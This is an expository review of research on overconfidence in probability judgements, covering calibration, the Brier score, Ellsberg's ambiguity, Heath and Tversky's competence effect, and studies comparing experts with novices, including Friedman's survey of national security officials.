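# Expert overconfidence in probability judgements, and Heath and Tversky's evidence on competence and ambiguity

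## What it means for a probability judgement to be overconfident

In research on judgement, people are overconfident when they are more sure of their judgements than their accuracy justifies. A doctor who is 90% sure of each of a hundred diagnoses, but gets only seventy of them right, is overconfident. As early as 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, urged weather forecasters to attach a number to every prediction to show how sure they were. Psychologists later tested whether the numbers people give are accurate, in studies of students, doctors, intelligence analysts and many others.

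Heath and Tversky (1991) reported in *Preference and Belief* that people who feel knowledgeable about a subject would rather bet on their own judgement than on a chance event they consider equally likely, and will pay extra to do so. This preference concerns how people act on their probabilities, so it differs from overconfidence, but the two are easy to confuse because either can lead an expert to stake too much on an opinion.

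### One forecast and many

A probability of this kind is a degree of belief. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) point out in *Calibration of Probabilities*, their review of the early research, that there is no correct value in the world to compare it with. We can check only whether the event happened, and we learn very little from that about the quality of a single forecast. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and then loses. The general may have judged badly or may have been unlucky, since a 70% chance of winning is also a 30% chance of losing. One outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

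Bad luck becomes a less plausible explanation for poor forecasts as their number grows. Generals should win about 70% of the battles they give a 70% chance of winning. Lichtenstein and colleagues imagine a judge who assigns .7 to 10,000 unrelated propositions, of which only 25 prove true, a result nobody would attribute to bad luck. Smaller samples can be informative too. Suppose someone gives 90% to each of ten unrelated statements, and six are true. If every statement really had a 90% chance of being true, a result that poor or worse would occur a little more than once in a hundred such sets. This suggests overconfidence, though one would want more than ten statements before saying much about the person.

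The share of predictions that come true is a good test of overconfidence only if the events are unrelated. Suppose a forecaster uses one polling model to give 90% to each of ten election results. All ten predictions come true if the model is sound, and none do if it is broken. The forecaster thinks the model has a 90% chance of being sound, so 90% correctly reflects the forecaster's belief about each result, but the share of correct predictions will be either 100% or zero. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) proves more generally that people who get no feedback on outcomes as they go can expect their probabilities to match the results only if they regard the events as independent. A hundred forecasts from one model may therefore amount to much less than a hundred separate tests of the forecaster.

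The judged probability is the probability a person states, and the hit rate is the share of their judgements that turn out right. Calibration is the match between the two, so things that a well-calibrated person puts at 70% happen 70% of the time. A person is overconfident when their average judged probability is higher than their hit rate, and underconfident when it is lower.

### Reading a calibration curve

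A person's calibration is usually shown as a curve. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe how to build one. The researcher collects many probability judgements about questions with known answers and sorts them into bins, such as 60% to 69%. The researcher then plots the share of true statements in each bin against the average judged probability. A perfectly calibrated person's curve would follow the diagonal, where the two are equal.

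Overconfidence appears differently on the curve depending on the task. In the half-range version, a person picks whichever of two answers seems more likely, then states a probability from 50% to 100% that the pick is right. Overconfidence puts the curve below the diagonal. In the full-range version, the person gives a probability from 0% to 100% that a statement is true. Overconfidence then makes the curve too flat, so it lies above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right.

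In Friedman's survey, national security officials were overconfident at both ends of the probability scale, and more so at the high end. Statements they rated 80% likely to be true were true 55% of the time, those they rated at 90% were true 57% of the time, and those they rated at 95% were true 62% of the time. Statements they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. A 10% chance of being true is a 90% chance of being false, but these statements were false only 68% of the time.

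A bad calibration curve should be interpreted with care. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn about questions that most people get wrong, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. A quiz with too many of these makes good calibration impossible for anyone they mislead. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) accepts that people can learn from calibration scores how wrong their past judgements were, and hence how to do better, but argues that the scores are a flawed guide to how rational those judgements were. This seems to me a limit on what the word "overconfident" can establish, because it describes a record, and a person can have a poor record after reasoning sensibly from misleading evidence.

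### The Brier score

A single number is often handier than a curve. The most common one goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square it. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up the squares for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives figures twice as large.)

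In the earlier example, the person gave each of ten statements a 90% probability, and six were true. Each true statement contributes (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each false one contributes 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 3.30 and an average of 0.33. Had the person said 60% each time, the true statements would have contributed 0.16 each and the false ones 0.36 each, for an average of 0.24. Someone who professed complete ignorance by saying 50% each time would have averaged 0.25, which is better than the score at 90% and slightly worse than the score at 60%.

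Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state a probability they don't believe, and the Brier score meets that aim. If you believe an event has probability p but state q, your expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Your choice of q doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p, so your expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when you state the probability you believe.

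The score mixes two abilities, however, and overconfidence concerns only one of them. Lichtenstein and colleagues set out a way of separating them that the meteorologist Allan Murphy devised. For yes-or-no events it comes to this:

Brier score = c(1 − c) + average of (r − h)² − average of (h − c)²

Here c is the overall share of events that happened, r is the stated probability, and h is the hit rate among forecasts with that stated probability. The first term reflects how hard the events are to predict. The second is the penalty for poor calibration. The third, which meteorologists call resolution, is the credit for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. For the ten statements, the first term is 0.24, the calibration penalty is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, and the resolution is zero because every statement got the same probability.

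Suppose three forecasters work in a town where it rains on half of all days. The first says 50% every morning, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones, and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). The second says 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest, and it rains on 80% and 20% of them respectively, for a score of 0.16. The third sorts the days the same way but says 95% and 5%, which is overconfident, and scores about 0.18. Most people would still prefer the overconfident forecaster to the one who always says 50%. As *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes, calibration is not hard to achieve if the forecasts don't have to be informative.

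Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor resolution. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, explain that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but cannot improve resolution. Anyone with a long enough record of the overconfident forecaster's judgements and their outcomes can learn to read "95%" as 80%. But relabelling the forecasts of someone who always says 50% would still give every day the same probability.

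### Three meanings of the word

Researchers have used "overconfidence" to mean several things that need not occur together. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorts the literature into three categories. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes he got five out of ten quiz questions right when he got three. Overplacement is thinking you did better than other people, like a student who thinks she got the best score in the class when half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that your belief is accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value of some quantity, such as the length of the Nile. If far fewer than 90% of a person's ranges contain the true value, the ranges are too narrow.

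Overestimating one's own performance is different from overrating it relative to others, and the two often move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores while believing they did worse than others, and on easy tasks the pattern reverses. A finding that experts rate themselves above their colleagues is therefore weak evidence about whether their probabilities are too high.

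Evidence about experts' probabilities comes mainly from ranges and from item-by-item confidence, where people answer a question and say how likely they are to be right. Moore and Healy object that the item-by-item method cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure that you got an item right is both. The objection is fair if the aim is to find the psychological cause. But someone who has to act on an expert's "90%" first needs to know how often such statements are true, and the method does measure that. Below, overprecision means overconfidence about a quantity, as shown by ranges that are too narrow.

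### Ellsberg's two boxes

The probabilities discussed so far are ones that people state. An older method, which Heath and Tversky trace to Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, is to infer people's probabilities from the bets they choose. For example, an experimenter offers someone a choice between winning $20 if it rains tomorrow and winning $20 if a ball drawn from a box is red, then varies the share of red balls until the person has no preference. If that happens at 30% red, the person's probability of rain is 30%. The method assumes that when two bets offer the same prize, a person's preference depends only on how likely they think each bet is to win.

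Ellsberg challenged that assumption with a thought experiment in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In the version Heath and Tversky use, one box holds 50 red and 50 green balls, and a second holds 100 red and green balls in unknown proportions. You name a colour, draw a ball without looking, and win $20 if it matches. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the first box.

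Let p be your probability of drawing red from the unknown box. If you prefer the known box when betting on red, p must be below 0.5. If you also prefer the known box when betting on green, 1 − p must be below 0.5, so p must be above 0.5. No single subjective probability can account for both choices, because p can't be both below and above 0.5.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal; he said he had put the question to people "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Heath and Tversky report that many experiments later confirmed the pattern. It does not seem to be a slip that people correct once it is pointed out, since Ellsberg found that a number of sophisticated people, including Savage, whose axioms the choices violate, wished to keep their choices after thinking them over. Whether they were right to do so is still open to argument. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa held that such preferences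 lead to incoherence.

Ellsberg's name for what people dislike about the second box is ambiguity, meaning vagueness about what the probability is. It depends on how much information one has, and also on how reliable it is and whether the sources agree. (Heath and Tversky have a different explanation, in terms of how ignorant the second box makes people feel.)

Uncertainty can be aleatory, arising from chance variation in the world, or epistemic, arising from one's own lack of knowledge. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, illustrate the distinction with the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Whether bin Laden was living there was an epistemic question, while whether equipment would fail on the night was largely an aleatory one. A draw from Ellsberg's known box involves only aleatory uncertainty, and a draw from the unknown box involves both kinds.

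### Belief and preference

Heath and Tversky argue that avoiding the unknown box does not show that people think they are less likely to win with it. The example "only shows that people prefer to bet on the clear event". A belief is the probability a person holds. A preference, in this setting, is how willing the person is to bet at that probability. Someone can think two bets equally likely to pay off and still prefer one of them.

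Overconfidence is different from a preference for betting on one's own predictions, though both can lead to poor bets. Suppose an analyst gives 70% to each of many predictions and is right 70% of the time, and is therefore perfectly calibrated. Offered either $100 for a correct prediction or a lottery ticket with a 75% chance of $100, the analyst still bets on the prediction, giving up $5 on average each time. A colleague has no such preference, but gives 90% to predictions that turn out right only 60% of the time. The colleague turns down a lottery ticket with an 80% chance of $100 because 90% is higher than 80%, and gives up $20 on average.

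Only the colleague is overconfident. Seeing a record of past hit rates might well correct the colleague's probabilities, but the analyst's are already right, so the analyst would learn nothing from it. Yet an observer who saw only the bets, and inferred beliefs from them using Ramsey's method, would conclude that the analyst's probability was at least 75% and diagnose overconfidence in both. To tell the two cases apart, the observer would also need the stated probabilities and the outcomes.

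## Experiments that compare experts with novices

Learning about a subject can make people more accurate and more confident, and if their confidence grows faster than their accuracy, they become overconfident. Stuart Oskamp measured both in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965). Eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students read about the life of a young man called Joseph Kidd in four instalments, starting with a short paragraph of basic facts and then covering his childhood, his education and his years in and after the army. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 five-option questions about Kidd's behaviour and attitudes and said how likely each answer was to be right.

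After the first paragraph, the participants were 33% confident on average and got 26% of the answers right. By the last instalment, their confidence had risen to 53%, but their accuracy only to 28%. Random guessing would have got 20% right. They kept changing some of their answers as they read more, but fewer each time.

This is good evidence about how extra information affects confidence, because the judges and the questions stayed the same throughout. It is weaker evidence about clinical expertise. Only eight of the judges were practising psychologists, and all the questions concerned one man, so if his life was untypical, it could have misled everyone in the same direction. Clinicians also seldom find out whether their guesses about a person's schooldays were right, so they have little chance to learn how far to trust them.

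### Bridge players

Gideon Keren compared expert and amateur bridge players in *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987). In bridge, two pairs of players bid against each other, and the winning bid, called the contract, commits one pair to taking a certain number of tricks. Players find out within minutes whether the contract succeeds. Keren asked them to state the probability that it would succeed once the bidding was over. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident.

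The experts had made the same kind of judgement thousands of times and had nearly always learned the result at once. However, practice may not fully explain their good calibration. People who misjudge the odds lose at bridge, and some of them presumably give up or never rise above amateur level, so well-calibrated players may be more likely to become experts in the first place.

This calibration does not seem to extend to every judgement about bridge. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive players predicted their own results before each session and received feedback afterwards. They knew how good they were relative to the others and remembered their past performance without bias, yet their predictions were overconfident. Keren studied different players, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to treat calibration as a trait that a person either has or lacks.

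### Computing professionals and students

Keren's two groups differed in skill and possibly in many other ways. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, addressed this problem by making each group expert in one subject and novice in another. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals 40 questions each. Half the questions were about the university, such as what share of its students came from San Diego, and half were about the computing industry, such as how many personal computers manufacturers shipped in 2001. For each question, people gave a low and a high value that they were 90% sure the answer lay between. The instructions told them to expect about four of the 40 answers to fall outside their ranges.

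Both groups' ranges contained the correct answer far less often than the target of 90%. When the answer was a percentage, the experts' ranges contained it 44% of the time and the novices' ranges 41% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the answer was a quantity, the figures were 43% for experts and 36% for novices, a modest but statistically reliable advantage. Even that advantage is slight compared with how far both groups fell short of the target.

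The experts did know more. A range contains the true value t if its midpoint m is no further from t than half the range's width g:

|t − m| ≤ g/2

Better knowledge brings the midpoint of a range closer to the truth, which raises the hit rate if the range stays the same width. On the percentage questions, the experts' midpoints were closer to the truth than the novices', but their ranges were also narrower, so the two groups' hit rates were about the same.

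In 2001, for example, 24% of the university's students came from San Diego. Suppose a computing professional with little idea of the answer says "20% to 60%". The midpoint is 16 points too high, but the range is wide enough to include the true figure. A student who says "26% to 36%" has a midpoint only 7 points too high, but the range excludes the true figure. The student's answer is more useful for most purposes, though it would be a mistake to treat it as 90% certain.

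On the quantity questions, the experts' midpoints were again closer to the truth, but their ranges were not narrower than the novices'. The students gave narrower ranges than the professionals on both subjects, even though they knew less about computing, and their hit rate on the computing questions was especially low. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students struggled to make these ranges wide enough because the answers were so large, averaging more than 27 billion. They therefore expect experts and novices to have similar hit rates in most cases, and regard the experts' advantage on quantities as an exception. They did not test this explanation, and a small advantage for experts on both kinds of question would also fit their results.

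Earlier research on ranges had produced similar results. Önkal and colleagues (2003) asked professionals and well-informed amateurs to predict exchange rates a day and a week ahead. The professionals tended to make better single predictions, but the two groups' 90% ranges did equally badly, containing the actual rate only 40% to 56% of the time. The professionals' ranges were no narrower than the amateurs', so the trade-off between accuracy and width does not always occur. Tomassini and colleagues (1982) obtained much better results from professional auditors, whose 98% ranges for account balances contained the true figure 93% of the time. But the experimenters had trained the auditors in detail and let them revise their answers, and there was no novice group, so it is hard to know how much auditing experience contributed.

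People who know more give narrower ranges, even though the easiest way to be right more often is to widen them. This may be because people want their answers to be informative as well as correct, as Yaniv and Foster proposed in the 1990s. If a house sells for $525,000, many people would think better of an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 than one of $200,000 to $800,000, although only the wider range contains the price. A listener can also tell immediately that a range is too wide to be useful, but may wait years to learn whether it contained the truth, and would need many such ranges to judge whether the speaker's "90%" can be trusted. The social rewards for a narrow range therefore come sooner and more reliably than the penalties.

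People who consult experts seem unaware of this. McKenzie and colleagues described the percentage task to another 136 students and asked them to guess the results. The students correctly expected experts to give narrower and better-centred ranges. They also expected the ranges to contain the truth about 75% of the time for experts and 48% for novices. The guess for novices was close to the actual 41%, but the guess for experts was about thirty points too high.

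The experts in this experiment knew their subject but were not practised at the task. A student may know the campus well but never have estimated what share of its students are local. In that respect, the experts resemble Oskamp's clinicians more than Keren's bridge players, who judged something they judge every time they play.

### National security officials

Friedman tested whether careers spent dealing with uncertainty make military officers, diplomats and intelligence analysts good at estimating it. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty countries who were studying at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College and similar schools in Canada and Norway. About three quarters were serving military personnel. The colleges made the survey part of their courses, and in most classes more than 90% of students took part, so the results do not depend on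 a minority who enjoy such exercises.

Each official judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for instance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Together they made 63,130 assessments. Only 57% of the statements they rated at 90% were true. When they expressed complete certainty (0% or 100%), they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen classes were overconfident, and Friedman found no significant difference between soldiers and civilians or between men and women.

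The officials' average Brier score was 0.280 (lower is better), and 68% did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Sixteen percent did worse than the 0.335 they could have expected from picking probabilities at random.

The officials did know something, since the statements they considered more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence worsened their Brier scores by more than their knowledge improved them. Of the statements they rated at 90%, 57% were true, so their average score on these was 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9², or about 0.354. Had they said 57% instead, they would have scored 0.245, which is 0.005 better than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50%. Saying 90% rather than 57% made their score more than 0.1 worse. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every one of their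 judgements.

The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were given. Friedman showed this by giving half of a group one version of a question and the other half its reverse. One half might estimate the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 questions they added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of them. It may be easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, or people may tend to agree with what they read.

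This tendency accounts for only part of the overconfidence. A total of 110% means that the officials rated each statement about 5 points too high on average. Their ratings were 33 points too high at the 90% level and 22 points too low at the 10% level. Subtracting 5 points from every rating changes these errors to about 28 and 27 points. The calculation is rough, because the tendency may vary with the level of confidence, but it suggests that most of the overconfidence would remain if the wording of the questions were balanced.

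Friedman treats the officials' answers as a measure of quick intuition, which is only one input to the judgements that governments act on, because officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision. Most questions also concerned present facts. The officials were even more overconfident in a smaller set of about 2,500 forecasts, but these questions may have been harder, so he does not conclude that predicting the future makes calibration worse. Unfamiliarity with percentages does not seem to explain the errors. When some officials answered in words from a scale that US intelligence agencies use, 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

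The survey is also limited as evidence about expertise because most of the officials were probably answering outside their own specialism most of the time. The questions covered military, economic and political affairs around the world, and an officer who has spent a career on submarines, for example, has no special knowledge of Boko Haram. The officials had also had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Every class told Friedman that this kind of feedback was new to them, and in a trial within the study, a two-minute briefing on earlier officials' errors improved scores.

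Friedman compares the officials with two groups from outside government. The first was 775 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They took the same survey as one of the National War College classes. The second was the thousands of volunteers who forecast world events for the Good Judgment Project, a research programme.

| Stated probability | True, national security officials | True, Mechanical Turk respondents | True, Good Judgment Project |
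| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials were about as overconfident as the Mechanical Turk respondents and much more overconfident than the volunteer forecasters. Neither comparison is exact. The officials' figures combine all the surveys, whereas the Mechanical Turk figures come from one. The Good Judgment volunteers answered different questions and could do research first, which may explain part of their advantage. The table covers only calibration, so it does not show whether officials knew more than the public about world affairs, though they may well have.

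### The strength and weight of evidence

*The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, proposes a theory that might explain why bridge experts are well calibrated and clinicians are not. Tversky included an earlier version in *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), a report to the US Air Force office that funded the work. The theory distinguishes the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). In a letter of recommendation, the warmth of the praise is strength, and how well the writer knows the candidate is part of the weight. Griffin and Tversky argue that people respond too much to strength and too little to weight, so they will be overconfident when striking evidence is unreliable and underconfident when reliable evidence is unremarkable.

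Coin tosses make the distinction precise. Suppose you know that a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and you think that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Each head then multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The final odds therefore depend only on how many more heads than tails there are. Five heads in five tosses and 19 heads in 33 tosses both give a surplus of five, so both make the odds 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. Yet five heads in a row look much more impressive. Griffin and Tversky found that, in problems of this kind, people were too confident after small, lopsided samples and not confident enough after large samples that were closer to even.

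They then looked for the same pattern in everyday predictions. A group of 111 undergraduates estimated the chances of twelve events in the following two weeks, such as the San Francisco 49ers winning or tying their next two games. They were 77% confident on average and right 62% of the time. Another 60 students predicted their own answers to a poll on social and political questions, which they took a couple of months later. These students were 81% confident and right 87% of the time. According to the theory, the results differ because people have a lot of evidence about their own opinions, even when they lean only mildly one way, whereas their views about football rest on vivid but unreliable impressions.

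The underconfidence result has some informal support. Griffin and Tversky asked 24 colleagues who were choosing between two job offers how likely they were to take each one. They gave the job they favoured an average probability of 66%, and 23 of the 24 took it. Griffin and Tversky acknowledge that people in that position may enjoy feeling that the choice is still open, or may not want to seem too sure of themselves.

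These experiments are less conclusive than their sample sizes might suggest. All 111 students were predicting the same twelve events, so a few upsets in one fortnight could have made the whole group look overconfident. The students who took the poll may have remembered their predictions and wanted to be consistent, which would have raised their accuracy. A more basic problem is that evidence about football games and political opinions, as Tversky and Griffin accept, does not divide easily into strength and weight, which the experimenters could set separately in the coin problems. Researchers may therefore be tempted to call the evidence strong but unreliable wherever people turn out to be overconfident, and a theory used in this way can explain almost any result.

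Griffin and Tversky expected experts to be better calibrated than novices when outcomes are reasonably predictable, but more overconfident when outcomes are barely predictable. An economist, for example, can construct a detailed and coherent story about next year's stock market, which makes the evidence feel strong even if the market is nearly unpredictable and the story deserves little weight. A novice who cannot construct such a story is likely to be less overconfident.

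Oskamp's result fits this well. Each instalment told the judges more about Kidd but hardly made their answers more accurate. Keren's result fits too, since the cards and the bidding carry a lot of information about whether a contract will succeed. But bridge players also get quick, clear feedback, as do weather forecasters, another well-calibrated group. We can't tell from cases like these whether calibration is good because the outcomes are predictable or because the experts soon learn how they did.

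Financial markets provide a better test, because prices are hard to predict even though feedback is plentiful. Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991) found that graduate students in finance were more overconfident than undergraduates when predicting changes in stock prices, as the theory implies, but McKenzie and colleagues note that the two groups' predictions were very similar. In the exchange-rate study by Önkal and colleagues, professionals and amateurs were equally overconfident in the ranges they gave. On this evidence, expertise does little to prevent overconfidence when outcomes are hard to predict, and there is only modest support for the claim that it increases overconfidence.

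### Does feeling knowledgeable raise confidence?

In Griffin and Tversky's account, experts are confident because their knowledge gives them strong impressions. Feeling knowledgeable may also make people more confident, whatever they actually know. Heath and Tversky used "competence" to mean this feeling, and studying its effect requires separating it from real knowledge.

In one study from *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015), 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then said how much they knew about 15 financial terms, three of which the researchers had made up. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, even after the researchers accounted for their actual financial knowledge. The pattern was specific to the subject. People who felt they knew a lot about biology, for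 example, were especially likely to claim knowledge of invented biological terms, which makes it less plausible that the researchers had only identified people who boast about everything.

These results are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. People who find many terms vaguely familiar, including invented ones, might reasonably conclude that they know a lot about finance. To test whether feeling expert has its own effect, the researchers changed how expert people felt by giving some an easy geography quiz and others a difficult one. They then asked both groups how familiar they were with various places. Those who had taken the easy quiz were more likely to claim familiarity with places that do not exist.

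Quizzes of this kind do change how knowledgeable people feel. In *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings*, people rated their own knowledge before and after a test. The ratings rose after an easy test, fell after a hard one and stayed the same in a control group. The fall was larger than the rise, so when researchers compare an easy quiz with a hard one, much of the difference may come from the hard quiz lowering people's opinion of their knowledge. The geography quiz may also have changed people's expectations of the next list, since after a run of easy questions they might naturally expect the places on it to be well known too.

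Another experiment raised confidence without a quiz. In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, some people watched a short video of a pilot landing a plane and became more confident that they could land one themselves. The video contained no instruction, so the extra confidence was unjustified. It also did not make the job seem easier, since viewers and non-viewers gave almost identical ratings of the expertise it requires, 4.39 and 4.36 out of 5. However, the experiment varied exposure to the task rather than feelings of competence, so a greater feeling of competence is only the most likely explanation for the effect.

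Claiming to know an invented place is a different error from giving 90% to answers that are right 60% of the time. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* reports a medium-sized correlation between such claims and confidence. It suggests that a feeling of knowledge might produce both, but also that they could be distinct. The geography experiment therefore shows that feeling more expert can make people claim knowledge they lack, but not how much, if at all, the same feeling would distort the probabilities they state.

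None of the other experiments on experts varied perceived competence on its own. Oskamp gave people more information, which would have made them feel better informed but could also have increased their actual knowledge. McKenzie and colleagues tested people on both subjects they knew and subjects they did not, which changes real and perceived knowledge together. Keren compared existing groups of players, and Friedman surveyed officials without manipulating how expert they felt.

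Real and perceived expertise can have opposite effects. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* that people with more actual expertise were less likely to claim knowledge they did not have, while people who considered themselves expert were more likely to. Real expertise also reduced such claims more among people who rated their own expertise highly. Professionals usually have more of both kinds of expertise than laypeople, so an experiment that only compares the two groups may find little difference in overconfidence even if each kind has a substantial effect. Researchers who recruit people based on self-reported knowledge, as Heath and Tversky did with followers of football and politics, may select for perceived expertise more than for accuracy.

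## How much of the measured overconfidence is a statistical artefact

Most of the evidence so far is a gap between how confident people were and how often they were right. In the 1990s several psychologists argued that researchers create part of this gap through the questions they choose, the form of answer they ask for and the way they sort the results. They were largely right about two-choice quizzes, where little overconfidence remains when researchers choose the questions at random. Their argument is much weaker for questions that ask people to estimate a range.

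### Random error in the stated numbers

People are not perfectly consistent when they state probabilities. Someone who feels about 70% sure may say 60% on one occasion and 80% on another. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, argued that this inconsistency can make the same judgements look both overconfident and underconfident.

Suppose a judge answers 1,000 questions and has an 80% chance of being right on half of them and a 60% chance on the rest. The judge reports the correct probability 70% of the time and the other one 30% of the time.

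| | Reported at 80% | Reported at 60% | Average report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 questions with a true chance of 80% | 350 answers, 280 right | 150 answers, 120 right | 74% |
| 500 questions with a true chance of 60% | 150 answers, 90 right | 350 answers, 210 right | 66% |
| Hit rate | 74% | 66% | |

Answers reported at 80% are right only 74% of the time, because 150 of them should have been reported at 60%. A calibration curve would therefore show overconfidence at the upper end. But the judge's average confidence and hit rate are both 70%, so the judge is not overconfident on average.

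The rows of the table suggest underconfidence instead, because the average report is only 74% when the true chance is 80%. Researchers who studied how people revise their opinions sorted judgements by the correct probability, as the rows do, and generally found underconfidence, whereas calibration researchers sorted them by the stated probability, as the columns do, and found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues pointed out that noisy judgements can produce both findings.

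Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, replied that average confidence minus average accuracy is the same however one sorts the answers, so it remains a valid test. Harvey (1997) also objected that people who blame noise seem to use "overconfidence" for something other than what psychologists had set out to explain. Brenner and colleagues are right about averages, but their reply means conceding that the slope of a calibration curve is poor evidence of bias.

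Noise can also shift average confidence, because probability scales have ends. Suppose a judge is guessing on a two-choice quiz, so the right report is always 50%, and random error pushes each report up or down by 10 points. The scale does not go below 50%, so the judge says either 50% or 60% and averages 55%, which is 5 points too high. With the same error, a judge who knows every answer says either 90% or 100% and averages 95%, which is 5 points too low.

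Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argue in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that nobody can tell the effect of random error apart from real overconfidence on a scale from 0% to 100%. Friedman's national security officials used such a scale, so some of their apparent overconfidence could come from erratic use of the numbers. Anyone who relied on one of their 90% judgements would be misled either way. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because averaging several judgements reduces random error but does little about a shared bias.

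### Trick questions

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that quizzes make people look overconfident because quiz writers like questions that most people get wrong, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north (Rome is).

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed that people who can't recall an answer look for a clue that is usually right. Someone asked which of two German cities is larger might consider whether either has a football team in the top division. In West Germany in the late 1980s, when only one of two cities had such a team, that city was the larger in 91% of pairs. A person who has learned this pattern will choose the city with the team, feel about 91% sure, and be well calibrated across all such pairs. If a quiz writer picks mainly pairs where the city with the team is smaller, the same person will feel just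 as sure but be wrong much more often.

To test this, they took a random sample of 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 people and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz to compare every pair, 300 in all. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. On the general-knowledge questions, their average confidence was 67% but they answered only 53% correctly, which is the usual overconfidence. On the city questions, their average confidence was 71% and they answered 72% correctly.

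When Gigerenzer and colleagues picked out 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions, overconfidence returned, so the subject matter does not explain the difference. But the result may also mean that people are overconfident on any hard set of questions, and that a random sample of city pairs is easier.

After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the general-knowledge questions, they estimated about 25 and got about 26 right, although their confidence in individual answers implied about 33. On the city questions, they estimated about 27 but got about 36 right. Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted that the estimates would be similar despite the difference in scores, on the theory that people base them on how they usually do in quizzes. The similarity suggests that the accurate general-knowledge estimate owed more to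 the typical difficulty of quizzes than to insight into the answers.

Brenner and colleagues then compared the two kinds of judgement when people had the same evidence for both. They gave 39 Stanford students short personality profiles, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive". Some students predicted how one person with that profile had answered a questionnaire, and judged how likely each prediction was to be right. The others estimated what percentage of people with that profile had given each answer. The two groups gave nearly the same numbers, and both were overconfident, with average confidence of 72% and accuracy of 60%. So asking for frequencies does not by itself eliminate overconfidence.

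Brenner and colleagues also disputed the claim about random sampling. Griffin and Tversky had drawn pairs of American states at random and asked people which had the larger population. Confidence averaged 75% and accuracy 68%, and people were more overconfident about voting rates and education levels, where their accuracy was close to chance. Across about 25 data sets with randomly sampled questions, confidence matched accuracy on average. But all five sets with accuracy of 65% or less showed overconfidence, averaging 7 points, and all four with accuracy above 78% showed underconfidence, averaging 5 points. Brenner and colleagues concluded that difficulty matters more than how researchers select the questions, and said they knew of no evidence that random sampling did anything except make questions easier.

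Juslin and colleagues supplied such evidence four years later. They gathered results from 130 groups of people who had answered two-choice general-knowledge questions.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 groups, selected questions | 73% | 64% | 9 points |
| 35 groups, randomly sampled questions | 73% | 72% | 1 point |

People were equally confident on quizzes with selected questions and quizzes with randomly sampled ones, but they were less accurate on the selected questions, as one would expect if those questions were misleading. Juslin and colleagues then compared only hard quizzes, matched so that accuracy was 65% on both kinds. Overconfidence was 10 points with selected questions and 5 points with randomly sampled ones, so difficulty cannot fully explain the difference.

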